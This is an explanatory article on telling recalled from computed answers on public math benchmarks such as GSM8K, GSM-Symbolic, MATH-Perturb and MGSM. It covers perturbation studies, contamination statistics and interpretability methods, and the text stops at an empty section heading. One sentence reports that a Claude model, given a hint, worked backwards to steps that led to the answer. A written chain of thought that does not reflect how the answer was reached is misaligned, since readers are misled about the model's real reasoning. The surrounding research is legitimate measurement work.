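# Telling recalled answers from computed answers on public math benchmark problems

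## What it means for a model to recall or compute an answer

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are published sets of test problems with known answers. In mathematics the answer is usually a single number. Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also available. A model that answers a published problem correctly may therefore have recalled an answer stored during training, or may have computed it from the numbers in the question. The score is the same either way, but only the ability to compute answers carries over to unpublished problems.

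An *item* is one benchmark problem together with its published answer. A *recalled answer* is one the model retrieves because the item was in its training data, regardless of the numbers in the prompt. A *computed answer* is one the model derives from those numbers. *Contamination* is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in training data.

Four benchmarks recur in this research. GSM8K contains 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems, all grade-school word problems that require only the four basic operations, according to Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) in *GSM-Symbolic*. MGSM contains 250 of those problems, with manual translations into ten other languages. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination,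 is a harder contest, and researchers use its 2024 and 2025 editions as sets of 30 problems each. All four are public, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub store benchmark problems next to their official solutions.

In an invented example, a baker makes 24 rolls, then 18 more, and sells 15. How many are left? The baker has 42 rolls before the sale and 27 after it. The 42 is an *intermediate value*, a number calculated on the way to the answer that does not appear in the question. If the first number is 26 instead of 24, the intermediate value becomes 44 and the answer becomes 29. A *number-perturbed variant* is a copy of an item with a number changed in a way that changes the correct answer.

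A model can answer the baker item with a *chain of thought*, writing out 24 + 18 = 42 and 42 − 15 = 27 before it states its answer, or with a *direct answer*, giving "27" immediately after the question. Models that normally write long reasoning can also answer directly. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave such models an empty, already closed reasoning section and asked for the number. First-try accuracy on MGSM was around 20% in English, French and Chinese.

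A chain of thought puts intermediate results on the page, where a reader can check them and the model can use them in the next step. But the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer. A model may reproduce a whole solution from its training data, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes cases in which the company's model Claude received a hint about the answer and worked backwards to steps that would lead there. A direct answer gives even less evidence because it shows no steps. If the model computed the answer, it did so internally before writing the first digit.

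Accuracy does not settle whether a model recalled or computed its answers. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) reports direct answers on GSM8K from Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times. Accuracy rose from 6.5% after one pass to 23% after four. Almost all of the gain came with the second pass, which also improved the model's results on benchmarks without arithmetic, so the gain is not clear evidence that the model used the extra passes for hidden steps.

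### Four routes to "27"

The simplest route is the **stored answer**. The baker item was in the training data, and the model retrieves 27 when it sees the wording again. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization strictly, as the near token-exact retrieval of a sequence seen before, which typically works only if the wording has changed little. Storage can also be looser. In research on factual knowledge, *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses "memorized" for an abstract representation of a fact that does not depend on one exact string. If a model has stored the baker item in that way, a paraphrase will still produce 27. Liu and colleagues treat robustness to paraphrase as evidence of reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence against this looser storage than against word-for-word storage.

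A model may instead hold a **stored method**. Thousands of training problems have the shape "makes some, makes more, sells some", and their solutions add and then subtract. The model retrieves this procedure and applies it to the numbers in the prompt. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated which training documents most influenced a model's written reasoning, and found that a document that influenced the reasoning on one problem tended to influence it on others of the same mathematical type. The answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared in the 500 most influential documents, while the answers to factual questions appeared there in 55% of queries for a model with 7 billion parameters and 30% for one with 35 billion.

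A model that relies on a stored method can fail when a small edit to the problem makes that method wrong. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) made such edits to MATH problems and tested models that wrote out their steps. One original problem seats ten people around a table, picks three speakers at random and asks for the probability that they sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the edited version the order also matters, because the first speaker must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The answer falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed half of 20 attempts, and in 30% of the failures it reduced the new condition to the old one and followed the old reasoning. The baker item allows a similar edit. If the second batch contains 18 more rolls than the first, rather than 18 rolls in total, the baker makes 24 + 42 = 66 and has 51 left, but applying "add,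 then subtract" to the stated numbers still gives 27.

In **full computation**, the model works out from the text which operations the problem requires and carries them out on the given values. Its method need not resemble the one taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a generalized helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices. Anthropic traced how Claude computes 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit.

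The remaining route to a correct answer is a **shortcut or lucky guess**. Given a problem containing 24, 18 and 15, a model that combined the numbers with plus and minus signs at random, keeping the 24 positive, could reach 57, 27, 21 or −9. If it discarded the negative result, it would be right one time in three. Shortcuts and guesses can account for a large part of a model's correct answers. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 factual prompts that earlier research had treated as cases of recall, and judged that the answers to 510 probably rested on heuristics. For example, a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. Another 365 prompts concerned facts so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorized them. The study tested facts rather than arithmetic, but in both areas a correct answer can come from a shortcut or guess.

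Computing an answer can include recalling stored facts. A pupil who remembers that 7 × 8 = 56 in the middle of a long problem is still solving the problem. In language models, recall and computation can mix even within a single arithmetic step, as Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) showed in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* for direct answers to bare sums such as "226 − 68 =". They traced the answers to many small rules in individual neurons (the model's smallest computing units). One neuron, for example, raises the score of results between 150 and 180 when the subtraction falls in that range. It takes several such rules together to produce 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", neither a robust algorithm nor memorization of the training data.

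The useful test is therefore whether the answer depends on the given values. By that test, a stored method and full computation both produce computed answers. So would a memorized table with an entry for every combination of the three numbers, which Shalev Merin leaves open as a possibility for problems with single digits. A model can also use more than one route at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a two-step path through Texas alongside a shortcut straight to Austin.

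### Looking inside the model

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. Meta's Llama 3 8B has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models use a separate token for each digit, so "27" takes two.

The model passes the tokens through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. After each layer, the model has a long vector of numbers at each position, called the *hidden state*. After the last layer, an output layer turns the hidden state at the last position into a score for every possible next token. If a model computes 42 as an intermediate step toward a direct answer, the hidden states should contain some trace of it.

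A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's hidden states. Nikankin and colleagues recorded the hidden states of Llama 3 8B on many sums that it completed correctly. For each layer and position, they trained a linear classifier to pick the right result out of 1,000 candidates, then tested it on unseen sums. The classifiers were highly accurate only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. On the baker item, a probe for the subtotal would try to read 42, but its success would not show that the model uses that value.

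The *logit lens* applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It needs no training. Liu and colleagues used it to follow the rank of the correct answer from layer to layer, but they tracked only the answer's first token. In a model that writes numbers digit by digit, 27 and 29 both begin with "2", so the first token does not distinguish the baker item's old answer from its new one.

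Probes and the logit lens only read. *Patching* intervenes: it replaces part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another prompt, and checks whether the output changes. Nikankin and colleagues ran "226 − 68 =" (result 158) and inserted the output of one component from a run on a random other sum, such as "21 + 17 =" (result 38). They scored the effect as

E = ½ · [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

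where P is the probability of a result before the patch and P\* the probability after it. The score is high when the patch makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely, and a high score marks a component that matters for the answer. The set of components that they found in this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these sums.

For word problems, patching is cleanest with a *minimal pair*, two prompts that differ in a single token, such as the baker problem with 24 and with 26. Suppose that patching one position from the 26 run into the 24 run changes the answer from 27 to 29. That position then carries something the answer depends on, which could be the intermediate result 44, a copy of the 26, or the final answer 29. Further controls are needed to tell these apart.

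### What each route predicts

The routes agree on the original item and part ways when the prompt changes or when researchers look inside.

| Route to "27" | 24 becomes 26 | Question stops before "sells 15" | Subtotal (42, or 44 after the change) in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | 27 again | 27 can still appear | Not needed |
| Stored method | 29 | 27 only by chance | Likely |
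| Full computation | 29 | 27 only by chance | Likely |
| Shortcut or lucky guess | No fixed answer; 29 if the shortcut uses the numbers | 27 only by chance | Not needed |

The rows for the stored method and full computation are identical because the method still works when the numbers change. Only an edit like the one with the larger second batch distinguishes them.

The last column is less conclusive than it looks. The absence of 42 does not prove that the model computed nothing, because it could subtract first, 24 − 15 = 9, and then add 18.

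Truncated questions pose a different complication because a model may have memorized the question as well as the answer. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 40% of a MATH-500 item that asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The model restored the missing words exactly, then wrote out a solution with the correct answer, 7. This is strong evidence that the item was in the training data, but the model could still have computed the answer rather than recalled it once it had completed the question.

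Where the problem is cut also matters. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) removed only the instruction that says what to find, and models that wrote out their steps still reached 20% to 40% accuracy. The paper takes this as a sign of memory, and reports that when some models answered correctly, their reasoning was identical to what they wrote for the full problem. But the baker problem without "How many are left?" still contains all three numbers, and most readers would guess the question. Removing the 15 is a much better test of memory.

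Changing the numbers in a problem is the most direct of these tests, provided that researchers record which wrong answer the model gives. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy declines when only the numbers in GSM8K problems change, again with models writing out their steps. A model that answers 31 to the changed baker problem probably made an arithmetic error, while one that answers 27 may have recalled the original answer, but an accuracy score counts both as errors.

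## Accuracy when the numbers in public problems are changed

Most studies that change the numbers in public problems report accuracy over a whole set of problems and do not record which wrong answers the models gave. If a model scores higher on the published problems than on copies with new numbers, it may have recalled some of the published answers. The gap may also be due to chance or to the copies being harder. The main studies all let models write out their steps, so their results apply to chain of thought and not to answers given without written steps.

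### From one item to many variants

A *symbolic template* is a problem with its numbers and names replaced by variables. Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 problems at random from the GSM8K test set and wrote a template for each. The problems these templates generate form the GSM-Symbolic benchmark.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one of the templates in full. A cook peels N1 pieces of food a minute and sautés N2 pieces in T minutes. How long does she need to peel and sauté TOTAL pieces? Her name and the food come from lists, and the numbers come from fixed ranges:

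- N1: 4, 5, 6, … 15
- N2: 20, 25, 30, … 50
- T: 5, 6, 7, … 20
- TOTAL: 60, 70, 80, … 200

The template also contains the solution. Peeling takes TOTAL / N1 minutes, and the cook fries TOTAL / N2 batches at T minutes each:

answer = TOTAL / N1 + (TOTAL / N2) × T

Some combinations of values make no sense in a grade-school problem. Peeling 100 pieces at 7 a minute, for example, would alone take 14.29 minutes. The template therefore requires both N1 and N2 to divide TOTAL without a remainder. Two variants that meet this requirement are solved with the same steps. With N1 = 5, N2 = 20, T = 6 and TOTAL = 100, the answer is 20 + 5 × 6 = 50 minutes. With N1 = 10, N2 = 40, T = 8 and TOTAL = 120, it is 12 + 3 × 8 = 36 minutes.

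The four ranges allow 20,160 combinations of numbers, but only 2,096 of them, about one in ten, meet both constraints. Generating many variants from one template therefore requires fairly wide ranges, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they widened theirs slightly for this reason.

The team also used software to confirm that no original values remained in the template text and that putting those values back reproduced the published answer. They read ten random variants of each template and, after testing the models, reviewed every variant that fewer than two models had solved.

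Each template produced 50 variants, for a total of 5,000 problems. The team arranged them into 50 sets of 100, with one variant from each template in every set, so each set is in effect a new version of the same 100-problem test.

### Drops and spread in GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The prompt contained eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps before answering. The table gives the results for nine of the models. The last column is the standard deviation of a model's scores across the 50 variant sets.

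| Model | 100 originals (%) | Variants, average (%) | Change (points) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | −11.6 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | −11.5 | 3.5 |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | −6.0 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | −5.9 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | −3.7 | 2.6 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | −3.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | −3.3 | 2.0 |
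| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | +1.5 | 1.6 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues claim that all models do worse on the variants, but o1-mini did slightly better. Still, for 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was above the middle of the variant-set scores. The researchers suggest contamination as one explanation, meaning that some of the test items may have been in the training data.

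Scores also differed between variant sets, although every set requires the same steps. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and around 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini.

The main variants change names and numbers together. To separate the two effects, the team also generated sets in which only the names or only the numbers changed. New names had a small effect. Scores still varied between sets, but they centred much closer to the score on the original problems. New numbers lowered the average and increased the spread, and changing both lowered the average further. This pattern counts against word-for-word memorization, because new names would disrupt that too. It fits memorization that doesn't depend on exact wording, but it also fits a model that has no memory of the problem and is less accurate with some numbers than others.

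### How much a drop on 100 problems can mean

The variant average is based on 5,000 answers, but the original score it is compared with is based on only 100, which limits the precision of the comparison. For example, Mathstral-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, scored 80 on the originals and averaged 74.0 on the variants, with a standard deviation of 3.49 between variant sets.

Suppose that the originals had no special status for the model and were simply one more set from the same templates. About 95% of such sets should then score within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

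74.0 ± 1.96 × 3.49 = 67.2 to 80.8

The score of 80 is inside this range, so chance alone could plausibly produce the six-point drop. For Phi-2, the range is 34.4 to 48.4, and its score of 53 on the originals is well above it.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reached a much stronger conclusion by testing instead whether the average of the 50 variant scores differed from the original score. For Mathstral, the standard error of that average is 3.49 / √50 = 0.49, so a six-point gap is more than 12 standard errors wide. But this calculation treats the original score of 80 as exact, when it comes from a single set of 100 problems and is as uncertain as any one of the 50 variant scores.

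Critics led by Desi Ivanova objected that the comparison involves two datasets and needs a test that allows for uncertainty in both. In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understood a problem would solve either every renamed copy or none, so any spread in results is a sign of weakness. They show that Gemma 2 9B does not meet this standard. Their argument about consistency is fair, but it does not help to detect recall, since a model can be inconsistent on problems it has never seen.

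### A re-evaluation with a mixed model

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the benchmark on 20 of the 25 models. They left out the four OpenAI models and one Microsoft model that they could not run on their hardware. The 20 models have 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. As before, the prompt contained eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps.

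For each language model, they fitted a generalized linear mixed model, a form of regression for data that come in groups:

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

*Correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Variant* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. *Id* identifies the template, and the term (1|Id) gives each template its own baseline difficulty. Written out, with P as the probability of a right answer, the model is

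log[P / (1 − P)] = a + b · Variant + u(Id)

Here a is the baseline, u(Id) is how much easier or harder one template is than the rest, and b is the effect of changing the problem. e^b is an odds ratio. A value of 1 means that variants are no harder than originals, and a value of 0.5 means that changing the problem halves the odds of a right answer.

The template term is necessary because 50 variants of one template are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Every variant of the cook problem requires combining a peeling rate with a frying time, so a model that can't do this will fail nearly all of them, and one that can will solve most. In the new runs, Gemma 2 27B got either every version right or every version wrong on 56% of the templates. Treating its 5,000 answers as independent would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

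To measure uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues refitted the regression 2,000 times for each model, each time using 100 templates drawn at random with replacement and all the answers belonging to each template. The p-value is twice the share of fits in which the effect had the less common sign. They had first used a single fit per model and assumed normality. The two methods disagreed about significance in around 11% of cases, so results close to the threshold depend partly on the choice of method.

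Accuracy fell on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, but the change was statistically significant at the 5% level for only eight. With 20 tests at that level, we would expect about one significant result by chance even if changing the numbers had no effect. After a correction for the number of tests, only Phi-2's change remained significant. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, with an odds ratio of 0.23.

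A result that is not significant does not show that the drop is zero. Llama 3 8B Instruct's 7.1-point drop was not significant (p = 0.078), while Mathstral's 6.9-point drop was (p = 0.042). Nineteen of the 20 models changed in the same direction, which would be extremely unlikely if each change were an independent coin toss. But every model answered the same 100 originals and the same 5,000 variants, so if the variants are slightly harder for any reason, all the models will tend to do worse.

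The new runs did not reproduce the old figures closely. The old and new accuracy drops differed by only about half a point on average, but the standard deviation of the differences was 8.3 points. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the published model versions had changed between the runs. A copying error may explain the two largest disagreements, which involve Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the original results table, both models have exactly the same variant score and standard deviation as their instruction-tuned versions. Gemma 7B lost 24.4 points in the original study and 0.3 in the new one, while Llama 3 8B gained 13.6 points in the original and lost 7.6 in the new one.

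### The effect of larger numbers

Variants can be harder because their numbers are larger. Długosz and colleagues extracted every integer written in digits from the original problems and the variants, and compared the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The variants were shifted towards larger values, with a test statistic of 0.12 (p < 0.001). This means that at the cut-off where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers below the cut-off is 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants.

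To find out whether this shift mattered, they gave every problem a digit load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its integers:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

For the baker item, with 24, 18 and 15, the load is 1.38 + 1.26 + 1.18 = 3.81. Changing 24 to 26 raises it only to 3.85, but changing 24 to 240 raises it to 4.81, since multiplying a number by ten adds one. The measure is crude because it ignores fractions, numbers written as words, and the difficulty of the operations.

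They then added the load, centred on its average, to the regression:

Correct ~ Variant + γ + (1|Id)

The coefficient of *Variant* now estimates how much harder a variant is than an original with the same digit load. The table lists the eight models whose accuracy dropped significantly in the first analysis, before correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | p, number size ignored | p, number size controlled |
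|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.043 | 0.133 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.025 | 0.207 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.013 | 0.239 |

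Larger numbers predicted more errors in four of the eight models. In Phi-3.5-mini, each extra digit multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.74. When number size was controlled for, four of the eight drops in accuracy were no longer significant.

However, those four drops did not all disappear. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio for variants rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size seems to explain a good part of the drop. For Gemma 2B, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the drop stopped being significant mainly because the result was already borderline.

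Mirzadeh and colleagues had looked at arithmetic difficulty themselves and judged it unimportant. They counted digits in the final answers and found more three-digit answers in the variants than in GSM8K, but no large increase in range. They also gave Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3-medium arithmetic problems without any story, at least 1,000 for each operation and answer length, and both models were almost perfect at addition and subtraction up to four digits. Finally, they checked the equations in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants.

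A difference of 0.6 points per equation adds up because a solution contains several equations. If a solution contains four and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the arithmetic will be correct throughout in 0.989⁴ = 95.7% of the original problems and 0.983⁴ = 93.4% of the variants. That gap is 2.3 points, compared with a total drop of 3.4 points for this model in the re-evaluation. The estimate is rough, because mistakes may cluster in a few solutions. It still shows that small arithmetic losses can explain much of a small drop, though not a 20-point drop like Phi-2's.

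Długosz and colleagues also tested the eight models with four other prompt formats. Two reworded the solutions in ordinary language, and two asked for a Python function, which an interpreter then ran. For five of the eight models, the drop in accuracy was not significant in any of the four formats. A drop that depends on the wording of the worked examples is weak evidence that a model has memorized the test items, though recall of memorized items could also depend on that wording.

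With one of the ordinary-language prompts, Phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 46.0% on the variants. When it wrote a short Python function instead, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. It could evidently set up the variants as well as the originals, but made more errors on them when it had to do the calculations itself. Długosz and colleagues conclude that its arithmetic is weak with larger numbers. But its accuracy still dropped on the variants after they controlled for number size, so there may be another explanation. A model that had memorized worked solutions to the original problems would also calculate more accurately on those problems, and using a Python interpreter for the calculations would remove that advantage.

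Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the behaviour of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral other than the repetition of patterns from training. They stress that they inferred this from behaviour alone and that confirming it would require examining the models' internals.

### Small edits that need a new method

GSM-Symbolic variants keep the method and change the values. Huang and colleagues took 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH and made two edited versions of each. The original method still works after their simple changes, most of which are numerical. Their hard changes, like the one to the seating problem, alter about as little text but make the original method fail. Twelve PhD students wrote the edits, a second annotator checked each one, and every edited problem had to have a different answer from the original. The 18 models tested received no worked examples, wrote out their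 steps and could not use tools.

| Model | Original (%) | Simple change (%) | Hard change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Simple changes reduce the strongest models' accuracy little or not at all, while hard changes reduce every model's accuracy a lot. The second result is difficult to interpret because the hard versions also require harder mathematics, so even a model with no memory of MATH would do worse on them.

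The errors are more informative than the drop in accuracy. One original problem asks for all integer values of n that satisfy an equation, and the hard version changes the equation and asks for only the smallest value, which is 10. o1-mini answered correctly in 75% of 20 attempts, and in the rest it solved the new equation but listed every solution, as the original problem had asked. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorization. The models had mostly memorized a method or the form of a question. Final answers identical to the original ones accounted for less than 10% of the errors on hard versions in all but three models.

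Mirzadeh and colleagues found a similar weakness when they added an irrelevant remark to GSM-Symbolic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Across all such problems, GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%. These models computed an answer from the numbers in the prompt but used an operation that the problem did not call for, which is a failure of method and not a sign of a recalled answer.

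The simple changes provide better evidence of recall because MATH has a training part, which developers may openly use to train models, and a test part, which they are supposed to leave out. Huang and colleagues took 164 problems from the training part and 115 from the test part. Accuracy should fall on both parts if the changed problems are harder in themselves, but mainly on the training part if models have stored the originals.

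Several smaller models show the second pattern. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on simple changes to training problems, but rose from 24.4% to 26.1% on simple changes to test problems. MetaMath-13B, a model specialized in mathematics, is an extreme case. It solved 32.3% of the original training problems but 7.3% of their simple variants, while on the test problems it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple variants. A difference in difficulty between the training and test problems is unlikely to explain this, since o1-mini scored about the same on both. By far the most natural explanation is that the models had memorized the training problems or their solutions.

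Results for the larger models are mixed. GPT-4o lost 7.9 points on the training part and 0.9 on the test part, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 4.9 points on the training part and gained 3.5 on the test part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost slightly more on the test part (7.0 points) than on the training part (5.5 points). Each of these changes amounts to at most 13 problems, so the differences between the parts could be due to chance.

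### Searching for the hardest variants

The studies so far drew their variants at random or wrote them by hand. Mondorf and colleagues instead searched each template for the variants that are hardest for a particular model. The models received five worked examples and wrote out their steps.

The search needs a way of scoring difficulty. Mondorf and colleagues collected 200 correct responses to variants of a template and averaged the hidden states of each response at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. These 200 vectors form a cloud with mean μ and covariance Σ. For a new response with average hidden state H, the score is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far H lies from the cloud while allowing for the cloud's shape:

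MD = (H − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ)

A high score means the response looks unlike the model's correct responses to the same template. On GSM-Symbolic with Llama 3.1 8B, a wrong response scored higher than a correct one 80% of the time.

The search starts with one variant and replaces one name or number at a time, within the template's ranges and constraints. It filters the candidates with a score that uses only the question and takes little compute. The search carries up to 16 variants from one round to the next. In each round, the model answers up to 16 new candidates for each of them, and the search keeps the 16 variants with the highest distances found so far. After 15 rounds, it has examined up to 3,840 variants of a template. By the sixth round, Llama 3.1 8B failed every variant the search had kept for half of the templates.

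Compared with the original GSM8K problems, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the variants that the search had examined and by 9.7% on the same number of random variants. Qwen2.5-72B's fell by 9.0% on the searched variants and 2.2% on the random ones. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust, losing only 2.3% on the searched variants. These 2024 models are the newest that the studies discussed here tested on GSM-Symbolic templates. Qwen2.5-72B's small loss on random variants is the figure to compare with the original GSM-Symbolic results.

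Mondorf and colleagues interpret the larger drops as a possible sign of contamination, but their experiment cannot establish this. Because the search is designed to find responses that resemble failures, even a model that had never encountered GSM8K would do worse on the hardest variants in a template than on an ordinary problem. To test for recall, researchers would have to run the same search on templates made from new problems that the model cannot have memorized, and compare the two drops.

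A training experiment in the same study suggests that much of the loss comes from weak computation. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the hardest variants from 70% of the templates, and its accuracy on variants from templates not used in this training rose from 69% to 83%. Practice on other problems would not have helped much if the model had failed only because remembered answers interfered.

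The search also shows that difficulty can vary widely within a single template. When Mondorf and colleagues sorted the variants of each template into 20 groups by score, Llama 3.1 8B solved more than 80% of the problems in the easier groups and 11% in the hardest. Testing a model on a single variant can therefore be very misleading about whether it can solve the underlying problem.

### What a drop can say about one item

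A simple calculation shows how loosely a drop is tied to the number of recalled items. Suppose that a model can compute the answers to a share *a* of the problems, and has stored the answers to a share *s* of the originals, regardless of their difficulty. It will score *a* on the variants and *s* + (1 − *s*)*a* on the originals. The drop is the difference:

drop = s × (1 − a)

For Mathstral, *a* is 0.74. If its six-point drop were entirely due to recall, *s* would be 0.06 / 0.26 = 0.23, meaning the model had stored 23 of the 100 answers. It could have computed 17 of those anyway, so only six would affect the score, and the score alone isn't enough to identify them.

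By the same formula, a small drop does not show that a strong model had stored no answers. GPT-4o solved 94.9% of the variants, so its drop could not have been larger than 5.1 points even if it had stored all 100 original answers. Weak models can show larger drops. For MetaMath-13B on the MATH training problems, *a* is about 0.07 and the drop is 25 points, which implies that it had stored the answers to around 27% of them.

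The calculation assumes that variants are otherwise as hard as the originals. If they contain larger numbers or need a new method, accuracy can drop even when the model has memorized nothing. Only a control group of problems that the model is unlikely to have memorized, such as the MATH test set, can separate the two causes, and it can do so only for the set as a whole.

For a single item, the model's accuracy on many variants of that item is more useful. As a check on their statistics, Długosz and colleagues report that accuracy on the original and accuracy on its variants differed by more than 80 points for between 2% and 10% of the templates, depending on the model. If the model solved the original and failed nearly all the variants, that item is a good candidate for recall. This pattern does not prove recall, because a model that solves one variant in ten will also solve the original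 one time in ten by luck. The 2% to 10% also includes templates where the model failed the original and solved most of the variants.

When a model correctly answers both the original problem and the version with changed numbers, it is still unclear whether it recalled or computed the original answer, since it may be able to do both.

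## Whether the old answer comes back, and whether half a question is enough

Some researchers record both whether a model fails when a number changes and whether it gives the old answer, such as 27 for the baker problem that starts with 26 rolls. The *matching ratio* is the share of variants with changed numbers on which a model still gives the original problem's answer.

Others leave the numbers alone and cut the question short, to see whether the model can fill the gap from memory.

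### One changed number

Liu and colleagues measured the matching ratio for direct answers in three R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these by training Qwen2.5 models to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1. For each model and each of MGSM's 11 languages, the team kept only the problems that the model solved with an empty reasoning section. One correct answer in ten attempts was enough, a criterion known as pass@10.

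They then made two edited copies of every problem. The first, *NumEdit*, raises exactly one number by a small amount:

- 0, 1 or 2 goes up by 1.
- Any other whole number goes up by 1 or 2, chosen at random.
- A decimal goes up by 0.1 if it is below 1, by 0.5 if it is below 10, and otherwise by 1.

The rule skips years, ordinals such as "3rd", and fractions such as "1/2". In the baker item, it could turn 24 into 25 or 26, or 15 into 16 or 17.

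The second copy, *Paraphrase*, keeps the answer the same. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded the problem and reordered its sentences, and a program rejected any version whose numbers did not match the original ones. The models answered both copies twice, once directly and once with a newly written chain of thought. These are the results for English:

| Model | Old answer after NumEdit, direct | Old answer after NumEdit, chain of thought | Correct after Paraphrase, direct | Correct after Paraphrase, chain of thought |
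|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 32B | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized some answers but largely recompute them. The matching ratio alone cannot support the claim that they recompute. The 32B model did not return the old answer on 68% of the edited problems, but the results do not show how often it gave the correct new one. A model that computed nothing and guessed badly would also have a low matching ratio.

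The paraphrase results are better evidence, but they do not rule out a looser memory of the problem.

The 32B model's failure on 19% of the paraphrases does not show that it depended on the wording. Suppose a model gets a certain problem right in one attempt out of ten on average. It has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which would put the problem in the selected set. If the researchers gave it ten more attempts at exactly the same question, the chance of at least one success would again be only 65%. The model would therefore fail some of the selected problems even without paraphrasing, and the researchers could find out how many only by repeating the original questions.

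### How much of the matching ratio is recall

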